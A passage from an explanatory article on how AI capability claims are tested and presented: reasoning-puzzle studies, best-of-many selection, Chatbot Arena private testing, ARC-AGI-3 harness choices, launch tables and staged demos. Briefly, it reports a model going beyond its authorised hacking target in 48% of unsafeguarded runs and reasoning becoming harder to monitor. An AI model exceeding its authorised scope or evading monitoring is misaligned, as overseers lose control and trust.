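On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better, and used less computation. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, the model began to write out less reasoning, although it was usually well below its output limit. Models given an explicit procedure for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping still failed at about the same size.

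The number of moves also doesn't explain the differences in performance between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare online, so models may have seen few of them in training.

*The Illusion of Thinking* drew coverage in The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) write in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* that critics of AI took *The Illusion of Thinking* as conclusive evidence that reasoning models can't really reason. The original paper's data show how accuracy falls as four kinds of puzzle get larger, and it describes the puzzles as "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks", though its title invites the critics' reading.

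### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, pointed out a plain error in the River Crossing experiment. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the experiment included such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues later restricted the analysis to fewer than six pairs. They maintain that this doesn't affect their conclusion, because most models had already failed with three pairs.

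Lawsen also argued that Tower of Hanoi tested how much a model could write. At about ten tokens per move, listing the moves for 13 disks takes around 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 available to some of the models. Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks but replied that the limit couldn't explain their main result. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 or 255 moves, and with eight disks the first wrong move came after about 40 moves. Lawsen agreed that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that the models ended their answers early rather than running out of tokens. One had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early could explain an incomplete list but not a wrong move near the beginning.

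When Lawsen asked for a short computer program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, several models usually got it right. There were too few trials for a reliable estimate, but the result suggests that the models knew the method. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they excluded programming tools to test whether a model could carry out the steps itself. They compare this to a mathematics exam that doesn't allow software. Both positions are reasonable because knowing a procedure is a different ability from executing it hundreds of times without error.

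Even a small error rate will make accuracy collapse on a long enough task. If a model gets each move right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it completes *m* moves with probability *q*ᵐ. Lawsen gives a version of this formula for tokens. For Tower of Hanoi, it produces the following chances of a perfect solution:

| Disks | Moves | If 99% of moves are right | If 99.9% of moves are right |
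|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% |

A model that made one mistake in every 100 moves would appear to collapse at about eight disks, much as the tested models did, even though it was no worse at later moves than at earlier ones. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so making the model ten times as reliable would delay the collapse by only three or four disks. Any system that sometimes makes mistakes will eventually collapse if it is tested on larger and larger puzzles. The useful results are the size of the puzzle and the kind of mistake that ended the attempt.

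A constant error rate doesn't explain everything, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake within 50 moves on the puzzle with 12 disks, but after more than 100 moves on the one with 10. Models also wrote shorter working near the point of collapse. Together, these findings suggest that models work differently on large puzzles, in addition to working for longer. Shojaee and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of words, so the mistakes weren't just due to chance.

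Neither Shojaee and colleagues nor Lawsen tested people. Most adults who knew the method could probably solve eight disks with a physical puzzle, but writing out all 255 moves without one would be harder. A person who slipped at move 40 would have failed by the paper's scoring, but few observers would conclude that the person couldn't think.

### Later tests of the puzzles

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still struggled at around eight disks. This supports Shojaee and colleagues' claim that output limits weren't the whole problem, but it doesn't show whether small slips or a deeper failure of planning caused the failures, because the model still had to get all 255 moves right. Two copies of the model working together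 did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without reaching the goal.

The results on River Crossing were very different. Using only puzzles with a solution, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved some with 100 pairs. Those puzzles are easier than they sound because the boat holds four, so one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time without separating anyone from their agent. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three. But the model also had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Shojaee and colleagues used for the three-pair puzzle that most of their models failed. The success rates are rough, with only ten attempts at each puzzle, but the early collapse on River Crossing evidently didn't apply to every leading model of 2025.

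In January 2026, *A model of errors in transformers* reported another Tower of Hanoi test. The models had to write the first moves of a solution with ten disks, whose labels were in random order so that the models couldn't recite a memorised answer. The prompt also told them which disk to move. If you write the move number in binary, the position of the last 1, counted from the right, gives the disk. For example, move 6 is 110 in binary, so the second-smallest disk moves. Even so, accuracy collapsed on long sequences. Since the models didn't have to find the method, the result suggests that they have trouble carrying out many steps, which is still a limitation for a model that works without tools.

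### Predicting failures from how models are trained

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that a language model's behaviour reflects the task of predicting the next word, the text it learned from, and the design of the network. They looked for weaknesses by using these factors to predict where models would have trouble, then testing the predictions.

One of their tasks uses rot-13, a simple code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet. People on the internet have used it for decades to hide jokes and spoilers, while a shift of, say, eight places is rare. Someone following the rule would find both about equally easy. A system shaped by the frequency of text in its training data should do better with 13. If a model did equally well with both, that would count against the theory.

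A tester without a theory might try one code after another, stop when the model failed on a shift of eight, and report that language models can't decode simple messages. The failure would be real, but readers wouldn't learn that the model could handle a shift of 13, or what to expect from a shift of five. A tester with a theory reports both successes and failures, because both are needed to check the prediction. The theory also predicts which weaknesses should persist in later models as long as training stays the same. Such a test still doesn't measure how often a model will fail in everyday use, because the tester picks tasks to check the theory rather than to match what people ask.

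GSM-Symbolic is partly based on a theory. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether changing the details of familiar questions hurts models' performance, as it should if models match patterns from their training data. But performance would also drop if the changed questions used larger numbers or if the original questions had leaked into the training data, so the result can't single out one explanation. Shojaee and colleagues proposed their explanation of River Crossing only after they had the results. To test it properly, researchers could take a common puzzle and a rare one with the same structure, and predict in advance that models will do worse on the rare one.

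McCoy and colleagues also write that they don't aim to criticise language models. They find the models more impressive when viewed as next-word predictors, because they consider it remarkable that such a system can decode rot-13 at all.

### A defence of studying reasoning failures

In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) defend this research. They argue that developers can learn what to improve from failures, which can often be traced to basic features of a model, but that isolated examples make the common patterns hard to see. They don't take a position on whether models reason as people do.

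The survey classifies each failure by the type of reasoning and by how far the failure extends. Some failures come from the design or training of language models and affect many tasks. Others are limited to one field, such as moral judgement. A third kind appears only when small changes to a question change the model's answer. Research typically begins with a simple test that exposes a glaring mistake, then moves to larger studies of how general the mistake is. This is a good answer to the charge that researchers merely collect embarrassing examples, provided the larger studies follow and report the tasks models pass.

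A survey of failures also can't show how common failures are, since it gathers work that found them. Such a survey can easily make old results sound current. Song and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that even advanced models such as GPT-4, released in 2023, struggle with tests of understanding other people's beliefs, though children find these tests trivial. They add that GPT-4o and o1-mini, both from 2024, can solve many of the standard tests but remain unreliable when the wording changes.

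Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist to make such claims easier to date and interpret. It includes the exact model version, the date of the test and whether the model could use tools. Of the papers on reasoning models that they could read in full, only 21.2% stated whether the reasoning mode was on.

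## How developers choose the results they publish at launch

When an AI company launches a model, it decides which examples of the model's work to show, which test results to publish and which rivals to compare it with. It also chooses how much computing to spend on each answer and which harness to use, meaning the software around the model that sets its tools, memory and number of attempts. If the company has trained several versions, it can submit the one that scores best. Any of these choices can make a model look better even when every published number is accurate.

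### How picking the best raises a result

The arithmetic of searching for failures also applies to successes. If a system succeeds on 20% of independent attempts, it has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 99.6% chance in 25. If the developer shows only a successful attempt, readers can't distinguish this system from one that succeeds every time.

Extra tries help less when a model keeps failing the same tasks. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch post for the model of that name, gives results for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had had a 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved 96% within four. Sol evidently had little chance on nearly a third of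 the tasks, however often it tried. Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four. OpenAI published both figures for each model, so readers can see how much the extra attempts added.

Developers can also make a model look better than a rival by choosing which tests to report. If two equally good models take 30 tests and luck decides the winner of each, the first has about a one in 1,000 chance of winning ten tests chosen in advance. But it has a 98% chance of winning at least ten of the 30, so its developer can almost always publish a table of ten tests that the model won.

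A developer can also fund the test it reports results on. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems on which its o3 model scored just over 25% in a demonstration, when earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch AI, which built the test, did not disclose the funding until the day OpenAI unveiled o3. The funding doesn't show that the score was wrong, but readers would have wanted to know about it to judge the test's independence.

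### GPT-2's unicorn story

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. The best-known sample was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI labelled each of the eight samples in the post with the number of tries it had taken:

| Prompt | Tries |
|---|---|
| Unicorns in the Andes | 10 |
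| A stolen train carriage of nuclear material | 1 |
| Miley Cyrus caught shoplifting | 2 |
| An article about GPT-2 itself | 1 |
| A battle from *The Lord of the Rings* | 1 |
| Homework on the causes of the US Civil War | 5 |
| A speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy | 25 |
| A rant against recycling | 25 |

That makes eight good samples in 70 tries, or 11%, if OpenAI stopped at the first good one each time. The post also says that GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics and could do badly on technical ones. Even the chosen samples had faults, such as unicorns with four horns.

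When OpenAI launched GPT-2, it labelled its samples with the number of tries each had taken, but it didn't say how many prompts it had tried and dropped. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that it had picked the samples by hand and was "engaging in some meta-cherry-picking", though it thought them fairly representative. In May 2019 it released about 250,000 outputs for each combination of model and settings, which gave researchers a much better view of what GPT-2 typically wrote. Few launches since have given the number of tries for each example.

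### Choosing among versions on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a score for each model that accounts for the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

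*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Arena let some companies test many unreleased versions of their models in private and publish the score of only one. Before releasing Llama 4 in 2025, Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had ten private versions in the first three months of that year, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena.

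Private testing can raise a score even if all the versions are equally good. Each version's score will be a little above or below its true level, depending on who happened to vote. These errors roughly follow a bell curve, so a single score has only a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard deviations too high. With 27 scores, the chance that at least one is that high is 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 is 2.0 standard deviations above the true level.

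| Equally good versions tested | Average error of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names to see how large the errors are in practice. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation of the error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high. That is enough to pass several competitors, but it corresponds to a predicted win rate of only 53% against an equally good model.

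Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain and got much larger results. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and in another about 50 points from 20 versions. These figures must rest on different assumptions, because more versions should produce a larger gain. The first implies that the versions' scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second implies about 27.

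The Arena replied that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that the gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It also noted that the two scores for the identical models had overlapping margins of error, as one would expect. Luck alone could plausibly produce a gain of the size the Arena gave. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard deviation of a score is about 6 points, so the highest of 50 scores would be roughly 14 points too high.

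Real versions also differ in quality, and the Arena says it is good to help developers find their best one. Singh and colleagues tested two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097. If much of that difference was real, choosing the higher scorer gave users a better chatbot, at least by Arena voters' standards. The spread of scores in a simulation should reflect both real differences and luck, but only luck makes the published score misleading.

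New votes gradually reduce the error that luck in testing adds to a score. If a version enters the leaderboard with 2,000 votes from testing and then receives 2,000 more, half of the original error remains. The Arena planned to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

The Arena also said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it published a score only for the model a company released. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was not satisfied because a company could still submit dozens of versions and hide the disappointing scores. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of private versions, and allowing each company perhaps three private versions at a time. They could not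 see the scores of Meta's 27 versions, so nobody outside Meta and the Arena knows how much Meta gained from choosing among them.

BetaKit reports that Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in the Arena that was tuned to please human voters and differed from the one it released to the public, and that the Arena changed its policy in response. New votes couldn't have corrected this, since they would only have made the score of the unreleased version more precise. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said that the company had "fudged" them, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), a Fortune article about a more recent launch.

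### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for the same model

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is part of a series built around tasks that people can solve but that are hard for machines. It consists of unfamiliar two-dimensional games without instructions. The AI has to work out the controls, rules and goal, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%.

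OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes much of this to the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so Sol could see its past moves and some short notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts. OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and having the model summarise the record when it grew too long, a step known as compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

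ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, used both approaches when it tested Astra in September. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model choose which notes to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these scores on games that the foundation does not publish:

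| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at its lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at its highest setting with the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run.

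OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% score in the opening paragraphs of its launch post. Its results table lists that score beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both of which come from the Standard harness. OpenAI says in a footnote that Astra used the company's own harness, but doesn't mention that the other two models used a different one. ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores together and treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies. It called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra was an artificial general intelligence.

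The mismatched comparison spread quickly. TNW, a technology news site, acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large improvement. For the other harness, the nearest available figure to compare with Astra's 99.9% is Sol's 38.3% on the public games, but the two scores come from different games.

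A better harness might also close much of the gap with Anthropic. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level using a harness built by Nvidia. That harness may have given Opus 5 more help than Astra had, so the two results don't show that the models are equally good. Still, given Nvidia's result, readers can't attribute the 70-point gap in OpenAI's table to the models alone.

OpenAI has a good argument for its settings, because developers can turn them on through its standard API and ChatGPT uses them too, so they better reflect what customers will get. A test that keeps erasing a model's memory may also badly underestimate its abilities. ARC Prize has an equally good reason to want one simple harness for everyone, since companies could otherwise compete by building better harnesses. It now plans to publish both scores for future models, with labels. It is a mistake to compare one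 model's score from one harness with a rival's score from the other.

### What OpenAI's launch table includes and leaves out

In a later version of the launch post, OpenAI's table has 34 rows of capability tests, along with six on safety and reliability. At least one model from Anthropic or Google has a score in 26 of the 34. Astra leads in 20 of these rows, ties in one and loses in five:

| Test | Astra | Best rival in the table |
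|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 65.7 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67.0 | 68.1 (Claude Opus 5) |
| FrontierCode Extended | 64.5% | 64.9% (Claude Fable 5) |
| FrontierCode Main | 53.3% | 53.5% (Claude Fable 5) |

OpenAI's table includes some tests that Astra lost, but the text around it is more selective. The text calls Astra the world's most intelligent model, although three Anthropic models beat it on the Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. It also calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date, although a rival leads in three of the six coding rows. Two of those three leads are tiny, and small differences in testing could reverse them.

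Blanks in the table are harder to interpret. Fable 5.1, Anthropic's latest model at the time, has a score in only 16 of the 34 rows. Some gaps have an innocent explanation. OpenAI says it left the two Fable models out of three biology and chemistry tests because they refused to answer most of the questions. Willison noted that Fable 5 had no published ARC-AGI-3 result to include.

OpenAI's table has no score for Fable 5.1 on the Coding Agent Index. According to TNW, the testing company Artificial Analysis gives Fable 5.1 a score of 70 on that index, three points above Astra. That score may not have been available when OpenAI first made the table. The table also includes no Meta models, and TNW reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 beat Astra on the Intelligence Index.

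Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than Sol on banking support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents, weaknesses that OpenAI's choice of tests doesn't reveal. OpenAI's launch table includes two long-document tests that the company designed, on which Astra scored 100% and 96.3%. The two findings on long documents may both be right, because a model can be excellent at finding items in a long text and still have trouble reasoning about them, but the table includes only the favourable one.

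Two companies may report results from different versions of a test under the same name, and someone who reads only the headline figures could compare them without realising it. According to OpenAI's footnotes, Anthropic had changed some tasks and the grading for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in the system card for Fable 5.1 (the technical document that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks). OpenAI instead reported Claude's results on the official version. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, OpenAI kept Claude scores that reflected three changes by Anthropic.

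### Scores that changed after the launch

Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that several figures had changed within hours. The rate reported for Astra on an internal test of hallucination changed from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. Fable 5.1's reported score on FrontierMath's hardest problems changed from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%. The reported scores of two Anthropic models on a health test rose, so the changes didn't all favour OpenAI.

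OpenAI told Forlini that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, harness and run, and that it had made corrections so that users could compare models properly. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, also thought late changes were normal. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score.

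These explanations are compatible, because random variation of a few points is what lets a developer get a higher score by rerunning a test. If a score has a standard deviation of 2 points and a developer publishes the best of five runs, the published figure will be about 2.3 points too high on average. That would be enough to change the winner in several rows of OpenAI's table.

According to the table's footnote, scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning that OpenAI used whichever reasoning setting did best on each test. For example, OpenAI sent journalists a draft that listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, the result at maximum effort, but the published post used the 99.9% from high effort. The difference is small, but customers have to choose a setting before they know which will work best.

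Chen would like companies to state what changed in a test whenever they revise a published score. This would help only if they had properly described the original test. Reuel and Hardy complain that Astra's system card gives almost no details of the hallucination test and omits the number of questions. Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra on its own knowledge test, down from 92% for Sol. OpenAI's 4.2% probably covers only false claims about what the model itself can do. Both tests show an improvement, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's figure could easily think that Astra almost never makes things up.

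### What a best result is good for

A single success proves that a system can do a task, even if it failed many times first. During one security test, Astra found two software vulnerabilities that nobody had known about. They need repairing however many attempts it took to find them. The best result can also be the right one for judging danger, because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once. OpenAI tested Astra's hacking abilities to find their limits, and ran two of the main tests without the usual safeguards. OpenAI says the released version refuses to write code that exploits such vulnerabilities.

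Best results are also useful to people who can check answers easily. A model that succeeds 20% of the time needs five tries per success on average, which may be acceptable for a slogan or for code with reliable automatic tests. It is much less acceptable for medical advice, where the user may not recognise the good answer among the bad ones. A developer can serve both kinds of user by publishing the single-attempt success rate along with the best result, as OpenAI did for SRE-Bench.

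Developers also publish some unflattering findings. OpenAI's launch post says that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, which makes it harder to notice if the model is planning something it shouldn't, and refers readers to the system card for details. It also reports that in a test with an impossible hacking task, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without safeguards. The comparison favours Astra, which never did so, but the figure is still useful to anyone who was using Sol.

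## Staged and edited product demonstrations

GPT-2 wrote its unicorn story, though OpenAI needed ten tries to get it. A selected success like this proves that a system can do the task at least sometimes. Some product demonstrations prove less, because the system never did what they appear to show, or did it with help that viewers can't see.

### Ways of staging a demonstration

The techniques in this table run from the closest to the system's real behaviour to the furthest from it.

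| Technique | What the system really did | What viewers may wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best take | The task, at least once | It usually succeeds |
| Cutting delays | The task, but more slowly | It responds at once |
| Hiding prompts or preparation | An easier version of the task | It managed without help |
| Remote human control | The movements a person commanded | It decided what to do |
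| Footage of a product that doesn't exist | Nothing | The product exists and works |

As with launch results, picking the best of many takes hides the failures, but the success it shows is real. Editing out delays matters a great deal if the system has to answer a spoken question or stop a car, but little if it summarises documents overnight.

A demonstration can mislead even when the robot really does the task, if the preparation is hidden. A robot that washes a cup after engineers have told it exactly where the cup is hasn't shown that it can find one in an unfamiliar kitchen. A remotely controlled robot shows even less, only that its hands and motors are good enough for the job, because a person supplies the judgement. In a commentary on Mondaq, a site for legal articles, the law firm McMillan writes that observers have found elements of remote control in several well-known demonstrations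 of humanoid robots. McMillan doesn't object to such help during product development, provided that the company discloses it.

### Tesla's self-driving video

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a Model X travelling from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. The video opened with the statement that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that "the car is driving itself." Elon Musk, the chief executive, promoted the video on Twitter, claiming that the car had needed "no human input at all."

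The New York Times reported in 2021, citing anonymous sources, that Tesla had mapped the route in advance and that a car had crashed during the filming. A named employee later confirmed this in a lawsuit brought by the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in 2018 when his Tesla crashed. In July 2022 the family's lawyer questioned Ashok Elluswamy, the director of software for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, under oath. Reuters made his testimony public in January 2023, more than six years after the video, in a report that KSL also published as *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*.

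Elluswamy said that the video did not show what a production car could do at the time. He said the car had relied on a 3D map of a predetermined route and wasn't using technology Tesla had deployed. Drivers had taken control during test runs. When the team tried to show the car parking with nobody at the wheel, a test car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot.

The reported testimony about drivers taking control concerns the test runs, so the car may have driven the whole route by itself in the take that Tesla published. But following a map made for one journey doesn't show that a car can handle streets its engineers hadn't prepared it for, and customers couldn't buy a car that did what the video showed.

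Elluswamy defended the video by saying Tesla meant to show what it was possible to build, not what customers could get in 2016. Musk reportedly told staff that the messaging would present a future capability, but as The Drive points out, the text at the start of the video is in the present tense. The Huang family's lawyer called it "obviously misleading" to show the video without a disclaimer. Elsewhere, Tesla warned drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stated on its website that its features did not make the car autonomous, which contradicted the video's opening text.

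The video was still on Tesla's website when Reuters published the testimony. The US Department of Justice had opened a criminal investigation in 2021 into Tesla's claims that its cars could drive themselves, but it did so after a series of crashes, and the investigation covered much more than one video. The video also does not explain Huang's death. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2020 that his distraction and Autopilot's limitations had probably caused the crash, and that Tesla's poor monitoring of drivers' attention had contributed.

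### Google's "Hands-on with Gemini" video

Google introduced its Gemini model on December 6, 2023, with a video in which Gemini appeared to talk, by voice and in real time, about what a pair of hands was doing on camera. In the video, it identified drawings, interpreted gestures, invented games and followed a sleight-of-hand trick, according to the law firm Kelley Drye.

Google gave Gemini still frames from the footage with typed prompts, and added the narration afterwards. The prompts that viewers heard were not the ones Gemini had received. Google had also told Gemini beforehand how to play one of the games.

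Enthusiasm for Google's hands-on Gemini video turned into controversy in little more than a day, according to Tech.co's *Did Google Really Fake Its Hands-on Gemini AI Video?* Google acknowledged that the video showed what using Gemini "could look like" and was not a live session. Critics could learn how Google made the video from the company's own blog post.

Google had included two disclaimers. The video opened with the line "Sequences shortened throughout", and in the description below it, which viewers had to expand by clicking "more", Google disclosed that it had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers. Both disclaimers were about time, so a viewer who read them carefully would still have believed that Gemini was following moving images and listening to speech.

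A few days later, Google vice-president Sissie Hsiao defended the video as "completely real" but conceded that Google had shortened parts of it, according to Fortune's *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (2023). Her defence has some merit if the answers came from Gemini, since recognising a drawing or a gesture in a photograph is an ability worth showing. But a system watching a sleight-of-hand trick live also has to notice which moment matters, and a person who picks the right frame does that for it.

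The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the American advertising industry, later opened an inquiry into the video. In September 2024, nine months after the launch, its parent organisation announced that Google had agreed to unlist the video (BBB National Programs, *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini*, 2024). The video would no longer appear in search results, but people could still watch it alongside the blog post. Because Google acted voluntarily, the Division never decided whether the video was misleading.

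### Apple's personalized Siri

At its developer conference in June 2024, Apple showed a version of its voice assistant, Siri, that could use personal information on a user's phone. Asked when the user's mother would land, Siri found the flight in an email and looked up its current arrival time. It then found the family's lunch plans in a message and plotted the route on a map. In a television advertisement for the iPhone 16 that September, the actor Bella Ramsey asked Siri for the name of a man from a meeting at a café a couple of months earlier, and Siri gave it immediately.

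Apple announced in March 2025, nine months after the conference, that these features would take longer than expected, and it withdrew the advertisement. John Gruber, a writer who had covered the company for two decades, then published an essay criticising himself for missing the signs. Gruber (2025), in *Something Is Rotten in the State of Cupertino*, ranks announced features by how much of them outsiders have been able to see:

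| Level | What outsiders have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No demonstration at all |
| 1 | Company staff demonstrate the feature in front of journalists |
| 2 | Journalists try it themselves under supervision |
| 3 | Developers and enthusiasts use a test version freely |
| 4 | Ordinary customers have it |

In June 2024, Apple's staff showed journalists several of its AI features. At one session, Gruber asked whether a tool that made an email friendlier gave the same result every time. The presenter undid the change and ran the tool again, and a few words came out differently, which convinced Gruber that the software was live. Apple never gave journalists a live demonstration of the new Siri. By March 2025, every Apple Intelligence feature that had reached customers was one that Apple had been able to demonstrate the previous June, while the delayed Siri features were still at level 0 on Gruber's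 scale. Gruber devised the scale after he knew the outcome, and it is based on one company's launch, but anyone at the press sessions could have noticed which features were missing.

How Apple made the original footage is still disputed. In April 2025, The Information quoted a former employee who said the demonstration had surprised members of the Siri team because they had never seen working versions of the features. The only new element active on their test devices was a coloured ribbon around the edge of the screen, according to BGR's *Report Reveals Behind-The-Scenes Drama Over Fake Siri Demo At WWDC 2024*. According to MacRumors' *Report Reveals Internal Chaos Behind Apple's Siri Failure* (2025), the claim is that the demonstration was "effectively fictitious".

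Apple's executives deny this. Craig Federighi, the head of software, told The Wall Street Journal in June 2025 that Apple had filmed "real working software" with a real language model, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple categorically denies Siri vaporware claims, and offers a better explanation*. He said the software became unreliable when people made unusual requests. In another interview, described in heise online's *Apple software boss*, he said Apple had a first version ready just before the conference and expected to release it by December or, failing that, in the spring. Over months of improving it, Apple then discovered the limits of its design.

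Both accounts could be accurate. Another team may have built a prototype that the Siri team never saw, or the prototype may have worked only for the requests in the film. Even on those requests, if Siri had found the flight, the lunch plans and the route correctly 90% of the time each, with independent errors, it would have failed to complete the whole sequence 27% of the time. On Federighi's account, the film was a selected success, while on the former employee's it showed a product that didn't exist. 9to5Mac asks how many takes Apple needed, which only Apple can answer.

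### The Siri advertising review and lawsuits

Apple's case was simpler for regulators and courts because customers couldn't use the features it had advertised. In *Apple Intelligence*, the National Advertising Division (2025) reviewed a web page that had "Available Now" above descriptions of AI features. Some of these features reached customers only in December 2024 or March 2025, and the new Siri hadn't arrived at all. A footnote in small print at the bottom of the page disclosed that some features would come in later updates.

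The Division concluded that the claims about the other features had been unsupported when Apple first made them, and that the small print was too far from the headline and contradicted it. It also found that the page wrongly implied that the new Siri was available. During the inquiry, Apple added a bold notice beneath each Siri claim saying the feature was still in development, and the Division accepted this. Apple disagreed with some of the findings but promised to follow the recommendations. The Division did not judge what the commercial showed, because Apple had permanently withdrawn it.

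Axios' *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence* (2025) reports that customers sued in March 2025, alleging that Apple had promoted capabilities that didn't exist and wouldn't for two or more years. In May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing. The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m* reports that the settlement covers about 36 million owners of the iPhone 16 and iPhone 15 Pro, who can claim between $25 and $95 per device. If every owner claimed for one device, each would get about $7 before legal fees, so the settlement can cover the $25 minimum only if most owners don't claim.

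A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval on July 17, 2026. Apple's lawyers proposed a claims period from late September to December 21, subject to the judge's agreement (Tsai, 2026, *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*). The settlement does not cover the shareholders who accuse Apple of misleading investors about the same features (Law360, *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*). Apple's request to dismiss their securities claims was still pending in May.

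Apple presented another version, Siri AI, in June 2026. Fortune (2026) describes an assistant that can use real-time information and data on the user's device, much like the one Apple promised in the 2024 film. Willison thought the features looked feasible with current technology, particularly since Apple was licensing a model derived from Google's Gemini. After 2024, though, he would not believe in them until he saw them.

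### Qualia's dishwashing robot

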